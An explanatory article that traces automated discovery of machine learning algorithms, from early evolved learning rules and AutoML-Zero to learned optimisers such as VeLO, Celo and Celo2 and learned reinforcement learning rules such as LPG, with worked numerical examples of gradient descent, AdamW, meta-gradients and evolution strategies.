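# From AutoML-Zero to code evolution with language models: how machine learning algorithms have been discovered automatically

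## What it means to search for a learning algorithm

A machine learning system gets better at a task by changing a model's parameters, which are numbers inside the model, in response to data. A learning algorithm is the full procedure that sets up the model, makes predictions and changes the parameters. People design most learning algorithms by hand, but since the 1980s some researchers have tried to find them automatically by generating candidate algorithms, training models with them and keeping the candidates that work. This work goes by several names, including meta-learning, learning to optimise and algorithm discovery. The main approaches differ in whether they represent a candidate as a neural network, a short program built from basic operations, or ordinary code that a large language model proposes.

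### A learning algorithm as a short program

Most searches concentrate on the update rule, the part of a learning algorithm that determines how the parameters change at each step. The simplest common rule is gradient descent. Take a model with one parameter $w$ that predicts $y$ as $w$ times $x$, and a single training example with $x = 2$ and $y = 6$. If $w$ starts at 1, the model predicts 2. The squared error, or loss, is $(2-6)^2 = 16$. The gradient is the slope of the loss as $w$ changes, here $2x(wx - y) = -16$, and the minus sign means that raising $w$ will lower the loss. Gradient descent moves $w$ against the slope:

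$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \alpha \cdot \text{gradient} = 1 - 0.05 \times (-16) = 1.8$$

The constant $\alpha$ is the learning rate. After this step the model predicts 3.6 and the loss is 5.76. Further steps bring $w$ closer to the correct value of 3. With $\alpha = 0.3$, the same step would move $w$ past 3 to 5.8 and raise the loss to 31.36.

A large network has billions of parameters, each with its own gradient. An update rule that turns gradients into parameter changes is an optimiser, and the standard hand-designed one is AdamW, which Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, built from an older optimiser called Adam. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) describes it as the default in many current software frameworks. For a parameter $\theta$ with gradient $g_t$ at step $t$, its usual form is:

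$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\, g_t \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\, g_t^2$$

$$\hat m_t = \frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t} \qquad \hat v_t = \frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t}$$

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \alpha\left(\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon} + \lambda\,\theta_{t-1}\right)$$

Here $m$ is a running average of recent gradients, which smooths out the noise between batches of data, and $v$ is a running average of their squares, which tracks their typical size. The constants $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how slowly old values fade from the two averages. Both averages start at zero and are too small at first, so the second line scales them up. Dividing $\hat m$ by $\sqrt{\hat v}$ makes steps similar in size for parameters with large and small gradients, and $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The last term, weight decay, pulls every parameter slightly towards zero with strength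 $\lambda$. Loshchilov and Hutter give $\alpha = 0.001$, $\beta_1 = 0.9$, $\beta_2 = 0.999$ and $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$ as defaults. The value of $\lambda$ varies in practice. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* gives 0.01 as a common setting, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.1 for language models.

In the one-parameter example, the first step makes $\hat m = -16$ and $\hat v = 256$, so their ratio is $-1$. AdamW raises $w$ by 0.001, and a gradient a hundred times larger would have produced the same move. Leaving out $\epsilon$ and the early corrections, the whole rule fits in three lines of code:

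```
m = 0.9 * m + 0.1 * g
v = 0.999 * v + 0.001 * g * g
w = w - 0.001 * (m / sqrt(v) + 0.01 * w)
```

Somebody chose every operation in those lines, and small choices matter. Common versions of Adam added the decay term to the gradient at the start, so the later division by $\sqrt{\hat v}$ weakened the decay for parameters with large gradients. Loshchilov and Hutter moved the term outside the division. They report a 15% relative improvement in test error on image recognition tasks from that edit. A computer can also try large numbers of such edits.

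### The inner loop and the outer loop

A search for a learning algorithm puts one optimisation inside another. The inner loop trains a model with a candidate algorithm, and the outer loop changes the algorithm based on the results. *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the inner loop trains an image classifier on one set of labelled pictures. The outer loop revises the formula for the loss, using results from two such sets, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. After the search, a classifier is trained with the final formula on a third set, CIFAR-100, to test whether the formula works on other data. Running the outer loop on a chosen set of tasks is called meta-training. It takes a lot of computation because scoring each candidate requires at least one training run.

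Anyone who sets up a search has to decide how to represent a candidate algorithm, how to produce new candidates, which tasks to score them on, and how to pick the winner. The representation determines the search space, which is the set of algorithms the search could in principle produce. Searching over neural networks produces a black-box rule, stored as weights with no readable formula, while searching over formulas or programs produces a symbolic rule that a person can read. The score used to rank candidates is called fitness, and the code that runs a candidate and returns its score is called the evaluator.

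Random search is the simplest way to produce candidates. It draws each one independently and keeps the best. Researchers mostly use it as a baseline because earlier results don't guide later draws.

Evolutionary search keeps a population of candidates. In one common version, each cycle picks a few members at random, copies the fittest, makes a random change (a mutation) to the copy, adds the result to the population and discards the oldest member. *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) used this cycle to evolve whole learning algorithms, and *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023) used it to evolve optimisers. Other versions add crossover, which mixes parts of two candidates, and some recent systems have a language model write the mutations. Evolution requires only a score for each candidate, so it works on programs as well as on numbers.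 A variant called evolution strategies is for candidates that consist purely of numbers. It repeatedly adds random noise to the numbers, scores each noisy copy, and shifts the numbers in the directions that scored well. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies this variant to black-box rules.

Meta-gradients use calculus instead of trial and error. Training is a computation, so we can differentiate its outcome with respect to its settings. In the example above, one step of gradient descent from $w = 1$ leaves a loss of $(32\alpha - 4)^2$. The derivative of this loss with respect to $\alpha$ is a meta-gradient. It is $64(32\alpha - 4)$, which equals $-153.6$ at $\alpha = 0.05$. Because it is negative, a higher learning rate would have helped. The meta-gradient reaches zero at $\alpha = 0.125$, the rate that takes $w$ exactly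 to $3$.

The calculation gets much harder with thousands of training steps. The standard software method stores every intermediate result, which would take terabytes even for a toy task of recognising handwritten digits, according to *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025). Engstrom and colleagues instead save a few snapshots of training and rerun the stretches in between, so storage grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. They also had to redesign the training routines to be smoother, because a small change in the settings can abruptly change the result of ordinary training, which often made the meta-gradients infinite or useless. Many researchers avoid long calculations by differentiating through only a short stretch of training, but this biases the answer. Meta-gradients also require settings that vary continuously, such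 as the weights of a neural network. They can't be calculated for the presence or absence of a line in a program without some continuous stand-in for it.

### How discovery differs from tuning

The constants in AdamW, such as $\alpha$ and $\lambda$, are hyperparameters, which are set before training begins. Tuning them does not change the formula, while algorithm discovery can. To compare the two, Chen and colleagues ran evolution on AdamW with mutations to the constants only, using four times the computation of their program search. The program search still reached clearly better fitness. The comparison used the small tasks of the search, so it does not show whether the freedom to change the formula also helps at full scale.

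Architecture search is more closely related to algorithm discovery. It automates the choice of a network's structure, meaning which layers it has and how they connect, but usually keeps the learning procedure that people designed. *Neural Architecture Search* (2018) surveys the field by search space, search strategy and method of estimating performance, and these categories apply to algorithm discovery almost unchanged. Architecture search and algorithm discovery are both part of AutoML, the automation of machine learning work. Goldie and colleagues (2026) distinguish algorithm discovery by its purpose, which is to produce new algorithms, whereas most AutoML fits human-designed solutions to new data. In practice the distinction does not always hold. They report that on an earlier benchmark, where language-model agents began from complete working code, the agents fell back on tuning hyperparameters.

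### Small dense spaces and large sparse ones

The choice of search space involves a trade-off. Real and colleagues observe that designers of architecture searches had filled their search spaces with good solutions by using components that experts already knew worked. Random search often does nearly as well as more sophisticated methods in such spaces, but the results lean towards designs people already have. A space of programs made from elementary mathematics has much less of that bias, but almost every program in it is worthless. Real and colleagues estimated how common good programs are for linear regression, about the easiest learning problem there is. Even when they allowed only the operations that a known solution needs and fixed the program's length to match, only about one random program in ten million beat the hand-designed reference. Evolution was five times as efficient as random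 search on that problem, and its advantage grew as the problems got harder.

The search space for optimisers is also very large. Chen and colleagues estimate the number of possible programs from the number of functions, variables and arguments available. With their 45 functions, and assuming five variables and two arguments per line, this gives about $3 \times 10^{27}$ nine-line programs. They scored more than two million random programs on a task that takes little compute, and the best was far worse than AdamW.

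One way to deal with sparsity is a warm start, which begins the search from a known algorithm. Goldie and colleagues (2026) tested one language-model agent that produced valid solutions 92.4% of the time when it started from standard implementations and 75.4% when it started from empty files. A warm start gives up some of the freedom of a large space, since the search may never get far from the human design it began with.

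### Proxy tasks and meta-overfitting

Most searches don't have enough compute to score candidates on the large models they are meant for, so they use proxy tasks with less data, fewer training steps and smaller models. In the work of Chen and colleagues, a proxy task took at most 20 minutes on one of Google's TPU chips, while the target tasks could be more than ten thousand times larger.

An algorithm that scores well on the proxies may do badly elsewhere. Meta-generalisation is how well a discovered algorithm works on tasks, models and training lengths that were not used in the search. Meta-overfitting occurs when fitness on the search tasks keeps rising while performance on other tasks falls. Just as an overfitted model memorises its training examples, the algorithm has adapted to the few search tasks, for example by including a constant that happens to suit them.

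Measuring how well a discovered algorithm generalises requires tasks that the search did not use. Real and colleagues used one group of tasks during the search, a second to choose among the winners of separate searches, and fresh data for the final comparison. The second group cannot also serve as the final test, because picking the best of many candidates on any set of tasks favours those that did well on that set by chance.

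### The first attempts

The earliest programs were meant to improve their own methods, a more ambitious goal than finding a better update rule. In the 1970s Douglas Lenat wrote AM, a program that found mathematical concepts by altering short pieces of LISP code. His 1983 paper *EURISKO* described its successor, which was also meant to discover heuristics, the rules of thumb that guided its search. Altering the code for a mathematical concept often gave another sensible concept, but altering the code for a heuristic almost always gave something useless. Lenat therefore designed a new language that spread each heuristic across dozens of labelled slots. Small edits in that language usually gave sensible heuristics, which were now denser in the search space. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown likewise came to stress the role of representation in AM's success. EURISKO could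 also rewrite its own control code, but Lenat reports that this always led to bugs.

Jürgen Schmidhuber (1987) took up the idea in his diploma thesis, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning*. He proposed that a system should treat every problem as at least two problems: solving it, and improving the strategies for solving it, with further levels above those. The thesis included a small self-extending language and some experiments. He conceded that the experiments showed no concrete case of self-reference, and that the available computers were far too weak to make one likely.

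Chalmers (1990), in *The Evolution of Learning*, gave up self-reference and kept the two levels apart, with evolution outside and learning inside. The inner loop trained networks with a single layer of connections. A candidate rule set the change in a connection's strength $w$ from the input $a$, the output $o$, the correct answer $t$ and $w$ itself:

$$\Delta w = k_0(k_1 w + k_2 a + k_3 o + k_4 t + k_5 wa + k_6 wo + k_7 wt + k_8 ao + k_9 at + k_{10} ot)$$

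Thirty-five bits encoded the coefficients, which allows about 34 billion combinations. Each run evolved 40 candidates for 1,000 generations, scoring them on 20 small classification tasks, where chance performance scored 50% and perfect learning 100%. In about a fifth of the runs, evolution produced the delta rule, $\Delta w \propto a(t - o)$, a standard hand-designed method for such networks. A run scored at most 40,000 candidates, so good rules must have been common in this space or easy to reach. Chalmers admitted that he had deliberately chosen a formula that could express the delta rule.

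The fitness scores depended on both the quality of a formula and the values of its constants. Two of ten reported runs found the delta rule, but one version scored 98.0% and the other 89.6%, because the second had a learning rate a quarter as large.

Chalmers also tested meta-generalisation, or how well the evolved rules worked on tasks not used in the search. The best rules from the ten runs averaged 92.3% on their search tasks and 91.9% on ten new ones. When the search used only one task, the best rules averaged 89.7% on that task and 53% on the new ones, barely above chance. The gap nearly closed once the search used about ten tasks.

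Chalmers thought the encoding was the harder problem. A bit string that allowed for backpropagation, the method that computes gradients in networks with many layers, would have to be either very complex or designed in advance to include it. Chalmers suggested using genetic programming, which evolves formulas as branching trees that can grow as needed. In 1994, Samy Bengio and colleagues used genetic programming to search for a learning rule.

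## Optimisers learned as neural networks

A neural network avoids the encoding problem that Chalmers described. It can represent a very wide range of functions, and its weights alone determine which one, so nobody has to list the possible terms of a rule in advance. In a learned optimiser, a small network replaces the update formula. The inner loop changes the model's parameters $\theta$, and the outer loop changes the optimiser's weights $\phi$. The resulting rule is a black box, so researchers have to study it through its behaviour. *Investigation into the Training Dynamics of Learned Optimizers* (2023), for instance, reports similarities between learned optimisers and Lion, an optimiser found by program search.

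### A network in place of the formula

Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, set the pattern for later work. Even their small models had thousands of parameters, and a network that read every gradient at once would have been enormous. They instead applied one tiny network to each parameter separately. It was an LSTM, a type of network that carries a set of internal numbers, its memory, from one step to the next. For a parameter with gradient $g_t$ and memory $h_{t-1}$, the network produces an update $u_t$ and a new memory:

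$$(u_t,\, h_t) = \text{LSTM}_\phi(g_t,\, h_{t-1}) \qquad \theta_t = \theta_{t-1} + u_t$$

All parameters share the weights $\phi$, but each has its own memory. AdamW has the same structure, since it applies one formula to every parameter and keeps a separate $m$ and $v$ for each. Unlike AdamW, the LSTM has to learn what to remember. Most later designs give the network running averages of the gradient as inputs, so it doesn't have to learn to compute them.

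To train the optimiser, Andrychowicz and colleagues had it train a model for 100 steps and summed the model's losses over those steps. They computed the gradient of this sum with respect to $\phi$, 20 steps at a time, and used Adam to update $\phi$.

The trained optimiser beat Adam and three other standard methods, each with a tuned learning rate, at training a network with 20 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits. It still beat them when the run lasted 200 steps, and when the network had 40 hidden units or a second hidden layer. It failed when the network's activation function, the simple nonlinear function inside each unit, was changed to ReLU, another common choice. Practical training runs often take many thousands of steps, but *Learning Gradient Descent* (2017) reports that the loss rose sharply on runs much longer than 200.

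### Why long runs are hard to learn from

The obvious remedy is to meta-train on longer runs, but meta-gradients become unreliable as runs get longer. Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers*, traced the trouble to a long product in the calculation, with one factor for each training step. The one-parameter example from the previous section shows the effect. Each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance between $w$ and its correct value by $1 - 8\alpha$, so after $T$ steps the loss and its meta-gradient are:

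$$L = 16\,(1-8\alpha)^{2T} \qquad \frac{dL}{d\alpha} = -256\,T\,(1-8\alpha)^{2T-1}$$

At $\alpha = 0.3$ the meta-gradient is about 358 after one step, 1.5 million after ten and 2.6 billion after twenty. In a neural network, the curvature of the loss replaces the 8 and varies during training, but Metz and colleagues still saw exponential growth in various settings.

The results of long runs also show the abrupt jumps that Engstrom and colleagues later had to smooth out. Metz and colleagues trained a small network for 40 steps with Adam, using 100 learning rates between 0.1469 and 0.1484. The runs began almost identically but ended with very different models. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, so it helps little when slightly larger changes have unrelated effects.

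Short training windows avoid these problems but introduce truncation bias, because meta-training accounts only for the optimiser's effects within the window. A small step can reduce noise in the loss immediately, whereas the benefit of a larger one may come after the window ends. In one experiment, Metz and colleagues meta-trained only Adam's learning rate, starting from a value close to the best one. Short windows lowered the rate and worsened the results, while windows of 1,000 steps or more raised the rate and improved the results.

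Evolution strategies avoid the long product because they never differentiate through training. They weight the noise $\epsilon_i$ in each of $N$ noisy copies of the optimiser by the loss $L$ that the copy produced:

$$\hat g^{\,\text{ES}} = \frac{1}{N\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \epsilon_i\, L(\phi + \epsilon_i)$$

The standard deviation of the noise is $\sigma$. Researchers usually draw the noise in pairs, $+\epsilon$ and $-\epsilon$, which makes the estimate much less variable. Suppose the only weight is the learning rate from the one-step example, with $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\sigma = 0.01$, and one pair of copies has learning rates of 0.06 and 0.04. Their losses are 4.33 and 7.40, and the formula gives $-153.6$, the same meta-gradient as calculus. The two methods disagree on a jagged loss surface because evolution strategies estimate the slope of a smoothed surface, in which each point is an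 average over its neighbourhood. The small jumps that ruin the exact gradient therefore have little effect on their estimate.

The drawback is cost. Every copy has to complete a whole training run before $\phi$ changes once, and cutting the runs into windows brings back the truncation bias. Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein (2021), in *Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies*, found a way to use short windows without the bias. In the ordinary windowed method, all copies start each window from the same partly trained model, and the formula uses only the noise from that window. In the persistent version, each copy continues training its own model from one window to the next. It draws fresh noise for every window and keeps a running total $\xi_i$ of all the noise it has received:

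$$\hat g^{\,\text{PES}} = \frac{1}{N\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \xi_i\, L^{(i)}_{K} \qquad \xi_i \leftarrow \xi_i + \epsilon_i \ \text{ at the start of each window}$$

$L^{(i)}_K$ is the loss of copy $i$ over the current window of $K$ steps. The model a copy has in its tenth window depends on the noise from the first nine, so the estimate uses the total noise to account for the effect of earlier windows. Vicol and colleagues proved that the estimate is unbiased for the smoothed loss if $\phi$ stays fixed during a run. In practice $\phi$ changes after every window, but the resulting error is small if the changes are small. When they meta-trained an optimiser on runs of 1,000 steps with windows of only four steps, their method reached lower losses than the ordinary windowed method, and its results varied less between attempts.

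### VeLO and the limits of scale

In 2022 it was still an open question whether meta-training on enough different tasks would produce an optimiser that worked on almost anything. Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) tested this in *VeLO* at a scale nobody has matched, using about 4,000 TPU-months, or one chip running for more than 300 years. They generated the tasks automatically by combining model types, datasets, loss functions and network sizes.

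VeLO has two levels. A network with two hidden layers of four units each calculates the update for every parameter. It has to be that small because it runs once per parameter at every step. A much larger LSTM runs only once per step for each weight matrix or other block of parameters. Its inputs include statistics of the block, the training loss and the fraction of training completed, and it outputs the weights of the small network. VeLO can therefore behave differently in different layers and at different stages of training. It has no learning rate to set, but the user must specify the number of training steps in advance. Metz and colleagues meta-trained it with evolution strategies on complete training runs, scoring it by the final loss.

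VeLO was tested on 83 small tasks, each of which runs on one chip in under an hour. Adam with a tuned learning rate needed more steps to match VeLO's loss on every task. It needed over four times as many on about half of the tasks and over sixteen times as many on 14%. VeLO also beat a close relative of AdamW on more than 85% of the tasks, although that optimiser was tuned with 1,000 trials per task and VeLO ran only once on each.

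These gains did not carry over to large models. VeLO began to fall behind a carefully tuned Adam on image models with about 300 million parameters, and was clearly worse at 650 million. On a language model with 8 billion parameters, it was unstable and did worse than an untuned hand-designed optimiser that used a quarter as much data per step. Metz and colleagues put the limit at around 500 million parameters, though later papers often give 600 million. Few of the meta-training tasks were even a twentieth of that size. VeLO also got worse on runs approaching 200,000 steps, the longest used in meta-training. It did poorly at reinforcement learning, and in one test a simulated four-legged robot learned only to stand still. Other researchers have since meta-trained a specialised optimiser for reinforcement learning, called OPEN.

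Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023), in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, also questioned the results on mid-sized tasks. Metz and colleagues had reported that VeLO matched or beat tuned Adam on five of six tasks from a public benchmark. Rezk and colleagues compared VeLO with five hand-designed optimisers, using default settings, on four tasks from the same benchmark. VeLO reached the lowest training loss on only one of them, and on ImageNet its training loss was more than twice that of Adam. The number of steps given to VeLO also needed tuning. On one task VeLO reached the target loss in time only when they understated the length of the run by a quarter, and on another only when they gave the full length. Their comparison is a harder test for VeLO than one against Adam alone, because different hand-designed optimisers win on different tasks.

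### Celo: a smaller design on a small budget

VeLO cost too much for most groups to reproduce or improve. In *Celo*, Moudgil, Knyazev and colleagues (2025) limited meta-training to 24 hours on one GPU and looked for gains in the optimiser's design and training method. For meta-training, they trained a network with a single hidden layer of 32 units on each of four image datasets, with the images shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels.

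Celo separates the direction of an update from its overall size. A small network computes an update for each parameter, and at each step an LSTM called the scheduler outputs one number that multiplies all these updates. The scheduler takes only the loss and training progress as inputs, because per-layer statistics differ too much from task to task. Moudgil and colleagues meta-trained the update network, froze it, and then meta-trained the scheduler.

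They also used task augmentation, which makes a few tasks behave like many. At the start of each run they draw a random number $\tau$ between 0.001 and 1,000, divide the model's initial parameters by $\tau$, and multiply the parameters by $\tau$ whenever the model makes a prediction. The predictions start out unchanged, but the parameters and gradients have a different scale, so an optimiser that works only at one scale will score badly.

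Moudgil and colleagues tested Celo on 17 new tasks, including small language models. They divided the final loss of the best tuned Adam run by Celo's, discarded the top and bottom quarters of these ratios and averaged the rest, so a score above 1 means the optimiser did better than Adam. Celo scored 1.20, while a reduced version of VeLO, meta-trained on the same four tasks with the same augmentation, scored about 1.00. This comparison favours Celo's design over VeLO's at equal compute, but it doesn't include the original VeLO with its full meta-training.

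| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Learned update rule and learned scheduler | 1.20 |
| Both parts, without task augmentation | 1.07 |
| Adam's update rule with a learned scheduler | 1.06 |
| Learned update rule without a scheduler | 0.99 |
| Both parts, meta-trained together | 0.89 |

These ablations suggest that the learned update rule helps on small tasks, since replacing it with Adam's lowers the score from 1.20 to 1.06. But without the scheduler, the learned rule only equalled tuned Adam. Meta-training both parts together led to meta-overfitting on the four tasks. All the test runs lasted 2,000 steps, the maximum length used in meta-training, so they don't show how Celo behaves on longer runs.

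### Celo2 and the step it takes from Muon

The scheduler turned out to be the part that did not transfer to large tasks. Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026), in *CELO2*, removed it and returned the choice of step size to the user. What remains is a learned update rule inside a frame of hand-designed operations. With `lr` for the learning rate, one step looks like this:

```
update the running averages
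for each weight matrix W:
    F = input features for every entry of W, rescaled
    D = network(F)
    D = orthogonalise(D)
    D = D / rms(D)
    W = W - lr * (D + decay * W)
```

The first line updates several summaries of past gradients. Three running averages of the gradient, with decay constants 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999, cover short, medium and long stretches of training. Another, with a constant of 0.95, tracks the squared gradient, as $v$ does in AdamW. Others track the mean squared gradient of each row and column of the matrix, a memory-saving technique from the hand-designed optimiser Adafactor.

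For every entry of the matrix, the next line collects these averages and the entry's current value and gradient as features. It divides each type of feature by its root mean square (RMS), a measure of typical size, taken across the whole matrix, so that the features have a similar scale in small and large models. The network, which is the only learned part of the algorithm, has two hidden layers of eight units and outputs the proposed change to each entry.

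The line of work on orthogonalisation comes from *Muon* (Jordan, Jin and colleagues, 2024), which reports that its hand-designed optimiser needs substantially less training data than AdamW. *MeqMuon* lists Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 among the large language models that use this optimiser.

*MeqMuon* (2026) explains that Muon keeps a running total of recent gradients for each hidden-layer weight matrix and orthogonalises that total before updating the weights. AdamW updates the remaining parameters.

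Any matrix $M$ can be written as $U\Sigma V^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ describe sets of perpendicular directions and $\Sigma$ holds the strength of the update along each one. Orthogonalisation replaces $M$ with $UV^\top$, which keeps the directions and makes all the strengths equal. Without it, a few strong directions usually dominate an update. Calculating $U$ and $V$ exactly would be slow, so Muon approximates the result with Newton–Schulz iteration, which needs only matrix multiplication. The version in Celo2 first scales the matrix down and then repeats one operation five times. Its effect on each strength $s$ is:

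$$s \leftarrow 3.4445\,s - 4.7750\,s^3 + 2.0315\,s^5$$

Strengths of 0.9 and 0.1 become about 0.68 and 0.71. A ninefold difference has almost vanished, although neither value is exactly 1.

The next line of Celo2 divides the matrix by its RMS, so the learning rate alone sets the typical step size. The last line applies the change and weight decay together, as AdamW does.

Moudgil and colleagues meta-trained the network on the same four 8-by-8 image tasks as Celo, with task augmentation. They used persistent evolution strategies with windows of 50 steps, on runs of 100 to 2,000 steps. Meta-training took 4.5 GPU-hours. They then used the resulting optimiser, Celo2, to train language models with 30 million, 124 million and 1.3 billion parameters. They estimated that the largest task was a million times the size of the meta-training tasks. Training stayed stable, and Celo2 reached a lower loss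 than both AdamW and VeLO. On an image model trained for 50,000 steps, 25 times the longest run in meta-training, Celo2 reached VeLO's final validation loss in about half the steps. On three Atari games it roughly matched AdamW, while VeLO stalled at much lower scores.

VeLO ran without tuning in these tests, as designed, whereas researchers tuned Celo2. They tried seven learning rates and several strengths of weight decay for the language models. They also chose the schedule, in which the learning rate rises briefly and then falls to zero along a cosine curve. Adam updated the language models' embeddings, the tables that turn words into numbers. Celo2 therefore does not meet VeLO's original aim of an optimiser with nothing to set.

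### How much of the gain is learned

Moudgil and colleagues ran most of their ablations on the 30-million-parameter language model, using a simpler version of Celo2 without orthogonalisation or Adam. The validation loss was 3.812, and changes to the network's training and design had large effects on it. The loss rose to 4.417 without task augmentation in meta-training, to 4.128 when the width of the hidden layers was halved to four units, and to 3.961 when the network's output was left unscaled.

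The network's weights were learned only from tiny images, but people compared these design choices by their loss on a language model. For example, a constant of 0.95 for the squared gradient gave a lower loss than 0.999. The language results are therefore not a fully independent test of meta-generalisation, in this case transfer from images to text.

On the 124-million-parameter model, the simpler version trained stably with the learned rule alone. Adding orthogonalisation lowered the loss, and using Adam for the one-dimensional parameters lowered it further. Both additions helped even when introduced after meta-training, but they helped more when also used during it, evidently because the network had adapted to them.

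The comparison with Muon best isolates the learned part. Moudgil and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter model with Muon and with a variant of Celo2 that multiplies its updates by 0.2, as their version of Muon does. The two optimisers then differ only in what they orthogonalise, which is an average of past gradients in Muon and the output of a learned network in Celo2. Celo2 had the lower loss for most of the run, but the final losses were 3.35588 for Celo2 and 3.35636 for Muon, and a difference of 0.0005 between single reported results is too small to show that either is better. Without the factor of 0.2, Celo2 finished at 3.36785, so this hand-chosen constant changed the final loss about 25 times as much as replacing Muon's average with a learned network did.

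Much of Celo2's advantage over AdamW may therefore come from orthogonalisation. The AdamW baseline for the language models also used a decay rate of 0.999 for its squared-gradient average, although Moudgil and colleagues call 0.95 the standard choice in recent language-model work. They report that orthogonalisation makes Celo2 take 1.3 times as long to run, and that it needs memory about five times the size of the model, compared with three times for Adam.

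Still, a network meta-trained for a few hours on tiny images ended up matching one of the best hand-designed optimisers on a language task. Moudgil and colleagues have not yet meta-trained it on language models, but they expect that doing so could improve it.

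## Reinforcement learning rules learned as neural networks

A learned optimiser uses the gradient of a loss chosen in advance, but in reinforcement learning, choosing the loss is much of the problem. An agent takes actions in an environment, such as a video game, and receives observations and occasional rewards. Its policy, usually a neural network, gives the probability of each action in the current state. Training should maximise the return, which is the sum of future rewards, each shrunk by a discount factor for every step of delay. Nobody labels the correct action, and a reward may arrive hundreds of steps after the action that earned it.

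Most hand-designed rules handle the delay with a value estimate, a prediction of the return from a given state. Suppose an agent moves, receives no reward and reaches a state with an estimated value of 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, the value of the state it left should be about $0 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9$. If the old estimate was 7, the rule raises it towards 9. Using later predictions to correct earlier ones in this way is called bootstrapping. The action also turned out 2 better than expected, so the rule makes it more likely. This difference of 2 is an estimate of the action's advantage.

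An agent follows a policy to act in one environment, and an update rule determines how any such policy changes with experience. In the work below, the inner loop trains an agent's parameters $\theta$, and the outer loop trains the weights $\phi$ of a network that acts as the update rule. This network usually supplies the loss or the training targets, which an ordinary optimiser such as Adam then uses to change $\theta$.

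### Learned Policy Gradient

Earlier searches had kept the value estimate and learned only how to change the policy. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) also searched for what the agent should predict. Besides its policy, each agent outputs a vector $y$ of 30 numbers with no preset meaning. The rule, called Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), is an LSTM that processes a stretch of experience from the last step to the first, so its output for one step can depend on later rewards.

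At each step the LSTM receives the reward, a flag for the end of the episode, the discount factor, the probability of the chosen action, and the vectors $y$ for the current and next states. It receives neither the observation nor the list of possible actions, so the same rule can train agents in very different environments. It outputs a number $\hat\pi$ and a target vector $\hat y$, and the agent's parameters change in the direction:

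$$\Delta\theta \propto \mathbb{E}\left[\hat\pi\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a|s) \;-\; \alpha_y \nabla_\theta D_{\text{KL}}\big(y_\theta(s)\,\|\,\hat y\big)\right]$$

The first term makes action $a$ more likely in state $s$ if $\hat\pi$ is positive and less likely if $\hat\pi$ is negative. If $\hat\pi$ were the advantage, this term would be the policy update of A2C, a standard hand-designed algorithm. The second term moves the prediction towards its target. $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures the difference between two probability distributions, and $\alpha_y$ sets how strongly the prediction is moved.

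Oh and colleagues trained $\phi$ with meta-gradients, adjusting it to raise the return that agents earned after a series of updates. Because of memory limits, they differentiated through short windows of training, as in the work on learned optimisers. The search was unstable because the vector $y$ is useless until the rule has learned both to give it a meaning and to use it. They added penalties for overconfident predictions and overly large updates. During meta-training, a simple trial-and-error procedure picked the learning rate for each environment, but people still have to choose it by hand for a new one.

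The 15 meta-training environments were of two kinds. In small grid worlds, agents collected objects, and in chains of steps, the first action decided a reward at the end. Agents updated their parameters every 20 steps, but many episodes ran for hundreds of steps or more, so $y$ had to carry information about rewards beyond those 20 steps. LPG beat A2C on most of these environments. A version that received an ordinary value estimate and learned only the policy update did much worse than LPG, which suggests that LPG's advantage came from learning what to predict.

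To find out what $y$ contained, Oh and colleagues trained a small separate network to calculate true state values from it. In new grid worlds, this worked almost as well as starting from a conventional value estimate. The network could also recover values for lower discount factors, which a single conventional estimate could not supply. The learned $y$ was therefore something like a value function, with extra information about when rewards would come.

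LPG then trained agents on Atari video games, which are far more complex than its meta-training environments. The agents exceeded human scores on 14 games, but LPG performed worse than A2C overall. Results on Atari improved with more meta-training environments, and the chains with delayed rewards helped especially.

### Learning only the penalty in PPO

A narrower search can keep most of a successful algorithm and learn one part of it. PPO, a widely used hand-designed algorithm, discourages large policy changes because the experience it learns from was collected with the old policy. Let $r$ be the new probability of an action divided by its old probability, and $A$ its advantage. PPO maximises the average of:

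$$rA - D(r,A), \qquad D(r,A) = \max\big(0,\;(r - \text{clip}(r,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon))\,A\big)$$

The clip function limits $r$ to the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, $A = 2$ and $r = 1.5$, the first term is 3 and the penalty $D$ is 0.6, which leaves 2.4. The total is the same at $r = 1.2$, so raising the probability beyond that point has no benefit.

In *Discovered Policy Optimisation*, Lu, Kuba and colleagues (2022) replaced only $D$ with a neural network. Mirror learning theory guarantees steady improvement and convergence to an optimal policy if the penalty is never negative and its value and slope are both zero at $r = 1$. They built the network to always meet these conditions. The guarantee assumes exact calculations, which practical training only approximates.

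Their network has one hidden layer of 128 units and takes eight simple combinations of $r$ and $A$ as inputs. They added PPO's penalty to the network's output as a warm start, so the network could have learned to add nothing if that penalty had been the best possible. They meta-trained the network with evolution strategies on a single task, Ant, in which a simulated four-legged robot learns to walk. They trained an agent for 30 million steps with each candidate network, and the search took two days on four GPUs.

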